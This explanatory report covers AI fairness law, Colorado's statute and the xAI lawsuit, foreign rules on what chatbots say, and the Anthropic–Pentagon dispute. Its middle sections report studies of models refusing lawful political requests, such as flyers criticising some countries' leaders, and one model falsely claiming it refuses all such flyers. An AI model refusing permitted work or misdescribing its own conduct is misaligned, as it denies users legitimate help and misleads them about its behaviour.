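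Suppose the developer instead retrains the model until it passes 60 people from each group. Whether this improves the tool depends on how many Bs can do the job. The table is based on the assumptions that 60 As can do the job, that the tool passes all of them, that the 30 Bs who already pass are capable, and that the extra places go to capable Bs first. Accuracy is the share of all 200 applicants whom the tool judges correctly.

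| Bs who can do the job | Accuracy when 30 Bs pass | Accuracy when 60 Bs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 85% |
| 45 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 60 | 85% | 100% |

If only 30 Bs can do the job, the change passes 30 people who can't, which is 30 mistakes in 200. If 60 can, the original tool rejected 30 capable people, and the change passes them. If 45 can, equal pass rates just replace 15 wrongful rejections with 15 wrongful passes.

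Supporters and opponents of the change can both sincerely claim to be defending accuracy. Someone who believes the original scores will see the change as ideology, because it makes a correct tool wrong about 30 people to produce a more appealing total, while someone who thinks the tool has underrated group B will see the original scores as biased.

The company may be unable to tell who is right. Its tool was probably trained on records of past employees, such as their managers' ratings. If those managers underrated capable Bs, the records could show 30 good Bs per 100 when the true number was 60. Measured against the records, the original tool would score 100% and the retrained one 85%, when their true scores are the other way around. To find out, the company could hire a random sample of the rejected Bs and measure their work without relying on the same managers.

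Better data wouldn't end the argument, though. Some people would want the company to hire more Bs even if the scores were right, to make up for worse schools or past exclusion. Others think an employer should never take group membership into account, so they would object to adjusting the scores by group even if they were wrong.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems and those that use them, called deployers. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The law's main duties therefore wouldn't have applied to a chatbot's answer about rent caps.

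Colorado's law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect residents from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Developers also had to document the risks for their customers, publish a summary of how they managed them, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Deployers had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

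In an ordinary employment case, the rejected Bs would sue the company that turned them down. Colorado would also have required the model's developer, if it sold the model for screening CVs, to consider in advance whether the model might produce a gap like 60 to 30 and to record what it had done about that risk.

The most disputed part of the law was an exemption in its definition of algorithmic discrimination for AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, a company could use AI to show a job advertisement to more Bs, so that 200 applied instead of 100. The exemption doesn't mention choosing among applicants, so it gives little support to a tool that passes weaker candidates. In the opening pages of its complaint, xAI leaves out the words about expanding a pool and presents the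 exemption as a general licence to discriminate for diversity. But the criticism has some basis, because an advertisement shown only to Bs deliberately treats As differently, and the law allowed that for some social aims and not others.

Colorado's leaders had doubts about the law. When Polis signed it, he wrote that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He overstated the contrast, since *Griggs* had recognized liability without intent more than fifty years earlier. In August 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called it "really problematic". Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

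### *xAI v. Weiser*

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. Its central claim was compelled speech, based on the same line of cases that a developer would use against a neutrality requirement. xAI argued that training Grok is a series of expressive choices, and that Colorado would force the company to rebuild the model around the state's views on fairness and race. It also claimed that:

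- the law was too vague, because it didn't properly define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and left the attorney general to decide what they meant
- the diversity exemption violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it approved some discrimination by race and sex
- the law regulated business in other states, because it applied wherever an AI system affected even one Colorado resident.

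The speech claim is in tension with xAI's description of its product. The company presents Grok as free of ideological bias, but also says its design reflects a "viewpoint-driven philosophy", since a company with no viewpoint would have less to protect. xAI also says that every way of complying would require changes to Grok's training data, internal design or fine-tuning, but its own list of techniques includes editing the system prompt. It could presumably edit the prompt only for customers who screen job applicants, without changing Grok's answers to everyone else. This might not be enough to remove the bias, but the complaint doesn't show that Colorado would have required more.

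xAI has a better argument about the law's breadth. The law counted "any use" of AI to generate content that became a basis for a decision. In the company's example, a judge asks an AI system to put job applicants' names, law schools and grades into a spreadsheet. The system makes no judgement about anyone, but the spreadsheet could still bring it under the law.

The word "unlawful" in the definition weakens xAI's complaint that the law punished mere statistical gaps, because a gap that an employer could justify under *Griggs* would arguably not be unlawful. It weakens the vagueness claim less, because the developer would still have to work out which gaps other laws forbid, in eight areas of life and for customers it might barely know.

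The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, relying only on equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies are of general public importance. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary, the department's complaint claimed that the diversity exemption authorised discrimination. It also claimed that the law compelled discrimination, because companies facing liability over "statistics alone" would adjust their models by race and sex until the numbers matched. In the department's announcement, Harmeet Dhillon, who runs its Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

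The claim about compelled discrimination is clearest when places are limited. If the company in the example can interview only 90 people, equal pass rates mean 45 from each group. Fifteen As who would have got an interview then lose it, whether or not the Bs who replace them are as capable. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Court ruled for the white and Hispanic firefighters who lost their chance of promotion. It held that an employer may discard results for racial reasons only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

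*Ricci* shows that fear of disparate-impact liability can lead to deliberate discrimination. It doesn't show that Colorado's law required any, because that law required reasonable care, not equal numbers. A developer could have complied by testing the model, removing irrelevant criteria and warning customers about gaps it couldn't explain. Still, a cautious company might have decided that equal numbers were the easiest thing to show an investigator.

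Colorado hasn't answered these arguments in court. Instead of defending the law, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause.

### The pause and the replacement

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted their joint request on April 27. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order, which requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules. The injunction would block enforcement while the case continues. Until 14 days after the court rules on that request, Weiser may not investigate or penalise anything that happens. Chung's reasons were that xAI didn't object and that a pause would save the parties money and the court time without hurting anyone else.

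The order did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, described the order as a temporary restraining order, but a judge normally grants one only after considering whether the challenger is likely to win, which Chung did not do.

On May 14 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. The bill had passed the state Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6. According to CFO Dive, the new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination, and so removes the duty that xAI had attacked. It also no longer requires risk-management programmes or annual impact assessments, Holland & Knight (2026) report.

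The remaining requirements mostly concern information and appeals. From January 1, 2027, developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Deployers must tell people when they use such a system. If the system leads to a bad outcome for someone, the deployer must explain its role in plain language within 30 days. That person can correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

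In the hiring example, this would help an applicant whose CV the tool had misread, but it would do much less about the gap between the groups. Each of the 70 rejected Bs could ask for a review, and 70 reviewers could each find the rejection reasonable without anyone comparing 60 with 30. But ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new statute sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer. It also cancels contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of a system, as Holland & Knight point out. A developer that might share the blame therefore still has a reason to test for gaps.

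The lawsuit was still open on November 16, 2026, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse copied the docket. By then, xAI hadn't asked for an injunction, Colorado hadn't filed an answer, and the only entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. Colorado proposed its rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general must adopt some of the rules by January 1. The pause also covers the replacement law, so that law can take effect before the attorney general can enforce it.

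If xAI continues, it will have to rewrite much of its complaint, because the duty of care and the diversity exemption no longer exist. Both of the Justice Department's claims were about those provisions. xAI could still argue that the new documentation rules compel speech. It challenged California's law on disclosing training data, but a district court refused to block that law, and the company's appeal was pending in April (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Although Colorado had already repealed its old law, the FTC singled it out in its July proposal, which treats such laws as pushing developers to deceive users (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

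### Decisions and opinions

Civil-rights lawyers reject the claim that such laws impose an ideology, because discrimination law regulates whom an employer turns away and leaves the employer free to hold and publish any opinion about race or sex. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. A manager who ranked the 200 applicants by hand couldn't defend the ranking as a protected opinion, and it's hard to see why buying the ranking from xAI should make a difference.

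This reply is very strong for the employer and for a developer that sells a hiring tool. It's weaker for the developer of a general-purpose model. If a company could comply only by retraining the model for everyone, a law about job applications might also change what the model tells a student who asks about affirmative action. Legislators could largely avoid this by applying the duty only to products that developers sell for making such decisions, and by letting developers comply with separate instructions or filters for those products.

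The R Street Institute rejects Colorado's approach, arguing that if the state can require models to reflect its view of equity, the next state or administration can require them to reflect something else. This objection applies whichever side is in power, and R Street had already raised similar concerns about Trump's order on "woke AI". It considers Colorado's law the more serious problem because the state was regulating models, not just buying them. R Street's position is more consistent than the administration's, which is that Colorado may not put an ideology into models but federal buyers may list the ideas a model should avoid.

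R Street's argument works well for what a model writes about politics. Applied to hiring, it would count against every discrimination law, including the laws against intentional discrimination that xAI says are enough, because they all enforce some government's view of fairness. R Street trusts competition for users to correct bias, but competition would do little here, because the employer chose the tool and the Bs it rejected aren't its users. If the 90 people the tool passes are good enough to fill the vacancies, the employer may never notice the capable applicants it missed.

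## What do other countries require AI models to say or avoid?

China requires AI models to uphold official values and avoid several kinds of political content. The European Union regulates manipulation, discrimination and risks to elections, but neither of its main laws on these subjects requires chatbots to be politically neutral. India came closest to a neutrality rule in March 2024, when its government told platforms their models must not show bias, but it dropped the strictest part two weeks later. Such rules can affect people in other countries because developers often release the same model worldwide.

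### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. In the translation used in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu 2026), the article bans content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". It also bans content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. Other bans, such as those on promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, have parallels in many democracies.

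In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The think tank CEIAS, in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, counts 611 generative AI services registered by November 2025. According to a Financial Times report that Paradis cites, officials review the training text and the model's answers. Developers prepare by removing problematic text and building lists of sensitive keywords, such as "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping.

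Under a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a model fails if it refuses all political questions. Developers need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, which covers topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes. Article 4 limits what the model may say in its answers.

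Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. It gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some answers left out the main point, such as one on internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Others were made up, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

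The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't fully explain the gap on more sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. That suggests the law mattered, although ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it less restrictive.

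*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

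The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on which side it took. The models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, but 42% of requests that only criticised one. A paired test that compared only pro-government and anti-government requests would miss most of this pattern.

Tests in English can also understate the restrictions. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models deflected 2% of political requests in English and 23% in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

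### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates some ways a company might influence voters, but it does not require political neutrality. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If a company's chatbot secretly favoured the tenants in a vote on rent caps, a regulator would have to show both the impairment and the harm. That would be difficult because experiments have found that hidden persuasion has small effects.

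The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence an election or how people vote. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and must make the systems appropriately accurate. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A general-purpose chatbot probably isn't high-risk just because some people ask it how to vote, since the category depends on what the system is for. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to democratic processes.

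The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services or it is part of a designated service. A company could comply by giving reliable information about polling places and labelling fake videos, even if its model leaned left or right.

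### The Dutch voting test

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested chatbots' political advice before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's chatbot with two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which show users how closely their views match each party's published positions. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right Freedom Party (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Several other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the views the testers entered exactly matched theirs.

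The two parties together had only about 36% support in the polls, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). But good voting advice should match the views a person enters, regardless of the parties' popularity. If the test profiles had been spread evenly across the 15 parties in parliament, an accurate adviser would have named these two only about 13% of the time.

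The chatbots recommended the PVV in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), so the net slant was only about five points to the right. The bigger problem was that they neglected most of the parties in between, which a left-right score would have missed.

The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on developers to prevent this use. It also argued that AI systems that give such advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) cites a University of Amsterdam survey in which 17% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI how to vote, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over.

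### India

India's rule began with a complaint about unequal answers. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way, but it answered more cautiously about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi had broken Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem.

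On March 1, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to ensure that their AI models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. It also said platforms needed the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable models to Indian users. After start-up founders and investors objected, Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups.

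The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15. It dropped the permission requirement, kept the language on bias and elections, and told platforms to label output that might be unreliable. It didn't define bias or set a test for it. The new advisory's legal force was also doubtful, because it relied on rules for intermediaries, which are companies that carry other people's content, while a chatbot writes its own answers.

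### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it asks about viewpoint | How officials apply it |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 Measures | Uphold official values and avoid banned political content | Assessment before launch, then audits and penalties |
| EU AI Act | No required viewpoint and no duty of neutrality | Bans on harmful manipulation, and duties that depend on risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | No required viewpoint and no duty of neutrality | Risk assessments by very large platforms and search engines |
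| India's March 2024 advisory | Avoid bias, without a definition | Permission before release for two weeks, then labels and general duties |

India's advisory and President Trump's order on federal purchasing are the most alike, since both call for neutrality and let officials decide what counts as neutral. India's experience supports the fear that officials will notice bias mainly when a model criticises them. But the complaint about Gemini had some merit, because the model seemed to treat similar questions about different leaders unequally.

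### Criticising leaders abroad

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, suggests that restrictions on speech may affect chatbot users far from the countries that impose them. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the research.

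The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution and the government as a whole. It used seven prompts to request a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two pieces involving violence. The Board ran each prompt five times in English from Australia and collected 13,524 answers.

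Models refused 34% of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of the requests about the permissive ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
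| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. Its refusal to criticise Turkey's president included the false claim that it didn't make such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". A user who saw only that refusal would have thought the model treated all leaders alike.

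The gap appeared only for some kinds of requests. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions in both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. The estimate for flyers and limericks is imprecise because it rests on only ten places. Using a statistical model, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1.

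### Why the models refused

The models may have been applying local speech laws. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do this when it cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, although a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation, because it protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. It may have learned to treat anything connected with China's territorial claims as sensitive.

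Concern for users' safety explains some of the refusals better than deference to rulers does. The flyer prompt said there was a protest in the country concerned, so when that country was Thailand, a model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyer there and could go to prison for it. The Board warns that models might refuse to help demonstrators in Brisbane, but none of its prompts mentioned a protest in Australia. The limerick prompt is a better test of deference because it implied no protest, and models generally refused it less often than the flyer. A prompt about a march in Brisbane against the Saudi government would distinguish concern for users' safety from deference to rulers.

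Training text is another possible cause. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a large open collection of web text closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. When they further trained Llama 2, an older open model, on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

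The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Human raters found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Translation alone probably didn't cause this, because on questions unrelated to China the raters chose the answer to the Chinese-language question only about half the time. Translation can't explain the Board's results either, since the Board asked everything in English.

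Training text can't be the whole explanation either. Google's two models presumably learned from similar text, but Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Post-training probably accounts for much of that difference. Such gaps may also depend on the task. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models on 50 factual claims critical of China, and Claude Opus 5 complied 83% of the time, compared with 70% for harmless political claims.

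### How a national rule travels

China's Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but a model's weights can retain political restrictions when the model is run abroad. The Board ran DeepSeek's models on American companies' cloud services, mostly on computers in the United States, and turned off the services' optional filters. DeepSeek-V3 still sided with China's authorities in all 60 of the opinions it gave about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of 56. R1 sided with Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so it didn't simply defer to governments. Chinese law may have caused the models to favor China's authorities, or they may have learned to do so from Chinese text.

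A government can also influence foreign models without regulating AI. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. State media are often free to read while many independent newspapers charge, so developers may collect more state media coverage. The researchers found no evidence that governments had done this deliberately to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

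American proposals would do little about either problem. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the Board's evidence with the FTC's draft policy on ideological steering, which he considers speculative. That draft is about distorted answers to factual questions, so it probably wouldn't cover a refusal to write a flyer about Xi.

An American neutrality rule could spread the same way if a developer complied by retraining the model it sells everywhere, instead of adding a filter or system prompt for American users. Social media companies already keep some restrictions local by blocking a post only in the country where it is illegal.

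## Must a developer serve every lawful user and use?

No general law in the United States makes a frontier developer serve every lawful customer or allow every lawful use. A developer can turn people away for almost any reason that discrimination law doesn't forbid, and few discrimination laws cover politics. Some people would change this by treating developers as common carriers, like railways and telephone companies. In 2026, the Pentagon similarly demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain.

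### What developers can refuse

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude through training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy may be only a promise when the Pentagon is the user, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models and has no technical means of enforcing the policy.

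These restrictions sometimes block people whose work is plainly lawful. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. A small laboratory with the same problem would probably have waited longer.

Developers also set limits by age and country. Anthropic has required users of its own app to be at least 18, while OpenAI has accepted teenagers aged 13 and over with a parent's permission. Neither company offers its products in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based in countries it doesn't serve. If a developer closes a customer's account, the customer usually has little recourse, because the contract leaves that decision to the developer.

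### One model, two products

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

In April, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure important software. It released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. A strict duty to serve everyone at once would have ruled out this head start for defenders, because Anthropic would have had to release the model to attackers at the same time or withhold it from both.

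Vetting customers also helps when the same request can be lawful or criminal. Suppose the town with the rent ballot hires a security firm to look for weaknesses in its voter register. The firm asks a model how to break in, and a thief sends the same request word for word. A model given only the text must help both or refuse both. A developer that checks customers first can help the firm and refuse the thief.

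The drawback is that Anthropic decides who passes. A new firm with no reputation may do the same lawful work as an established one and still get the weaker product, and no general law gives it a right to appeal.

### Inns, railways and telephones

The duty to serve all comers began with trades that travellers depended on. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), the English judge John Holt wrote that a traveller could sue a blacksmith who refused to shoe a horse, or an innkeeper who had room but turned away a guest. American railways later gave favoured shippers secret discounts, and in 1887 Congress required railways to charge reasonable rates and banned undue preferences. Congress extended the law to telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 still requires telephone companies to provide service "upon reasonable request".

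Courts have never agreed on a single justification for the duty. One is that the business offers its services to the public at large, so it can't choose whom to serve. Another is that customers have nowhere else to go. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses, which nine firms controlled. A third is that many carriers had received public help, such as the power to take land for railway tracks.

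In *LLMs Should Be Common Carriers*, Vryonis applies this history to AI. Telephone companies spent heavily on their networks and earned the money back by charging for access, but they couldn't decide who made lawful calls. A telephone company that supports the tenants can't disconnect the landlords' group for that reason. Vryonis thinks AI developers should likewise provide a neutral service, while charging whatever customers will pay and competing on quality, speed and price. If people increasingly study, work and apply for jobs through AI models, losing access to these models could become as serious as losing a telephone line.

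Developers meet some of the traditional conditions. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public at standard prices, much as an inn offers rooms. Anthropic, by contrast, decides case by case who gets access to Mythos, and American courts treat such individual decisions as a sign that a business isn't a common carrier.

Developers also have less market power than the old telephone monopoly. David Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the Bell System controlled more than 85% of local telephone service before its breakup. He argues that an industry with huge fixed costs can still support several competitors, and gives today's mobile networks as an example. But those networks are still common carriers for ordinary calls, so competition doesn't defeat the common-carrier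 argument.

### How a model differs from a telephone line

A model composes its answers, whereas telephone networks are, in Lawrence's words, "merely passive pipes". In 1976 a federal appeals court described common carriers of communications as systems whose customers transmit "intelligence of their own design and choosing". When a landlord asks a model for a leaflet on a particular subject, most of the wording comes from the model.

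This makes a duty to serve much harder to define. A telephone company complies by connecting the call, but a developer could give the landlords an account, answer every request and still write them only three hedged paragraphs. To prevent that, a regulator would have to judge the leaflets, which brings back all the problems of a neutrality requirement.

Even traditional carriers didn't have to accept everything. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerine exploded in Wells Fargo's San Francisco office when workers tried to open it. The Supreme Court held in 1872 that the company didn't have to pay for damage to other tenants' parts of the building, because it had no reason to suspect what was in the crate. The Court added that a carrier may refuse a package if it has good grounds to think the contents are dangerous. An AI developer has a weaker claim to ignorance, because its model processes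 every request. Unlike a telephone line, the model can also supply dangerous knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks.

AI developers also have no settled protection from liability comparable to that of telegraph companies, which were generally liable for a defamatory message only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was defamatory. A widow is already suing OpenAI over the help ChatGPT allegedly gave a gunman. It would be unfair to force a developer to answer a request and then hold it responsible for the answer. Legislators could grant immunity for answers the law compels, but then some victims would have nobody to sue, and developers would have less reason to make those answers safe.

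Vryonis's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to accounts than to requests. A company can sell the landlords and the tenants the same subscription without knowing what either will ask, but if it promises to help with every lawful request, it takes some responsibility for what it writes. In cases like the voter register, it may also be unable to tell which requests are lawful.

### Turning customers away for their politics

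Public accommodations laws limit which customers a business open to the public may refuse. The main federal one, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places, and forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia held that Title II didn't cover AOL's chat rooms, because they weren't a physical place. An 1866 statute partly fills this gap by giving people of every race the same right to make contracts, so a developer that refused accounts to Black customers would violate it.

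Some state laws reach further. California's Unruh Act covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", including online ones. In *White v. Square* (2019), a lawyer sued a payments company whose terms of service barred bankruptcy lawyers. California's Supreme Court held that he could sue even though he had read the terms and left without signing up. The court didn't decide whether the Act protects people from exclusion because of their occupation. Still, the case shows that a usage policy can be the basis of a discrimination claim.

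Neither federal public accommodations law nor most states' laws protect political affiliation. Seattle protects political ideology, and Washington, D.C. protects people who belong to or endorse a party. The conservative group Freedom Watch relied on the D.C. law when it accused Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple of suppressing conservative views. It lost in 2020 because the law then covered only physical places. The District has since extended the law to businesses with no physical location there, so a developer that closed Washington residents' accounts because they were Republicans could probably face a claim.

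Northern Ireland also bans discrimination by political opinion in the sale of goods and services. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery refused to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court ruled for the bakers because they objected to the message, not the customer, and would have refused that cake to anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer could refuse all requests for leaflets against the rent cap, but it couldn't refuse to write a landlord's birthday invitations just because the landlord opposed the cap.

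### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets on its own.

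In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". The surveillance argument challenges the idea that lawful uses are not the provider's concern, since a use may be lawful only because legislators haven't yet considered it.

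The Pentagon answered that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to the California court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

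Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

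The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported that no American company was known to have received either designation before. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9 because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear cases under one of the statutes.

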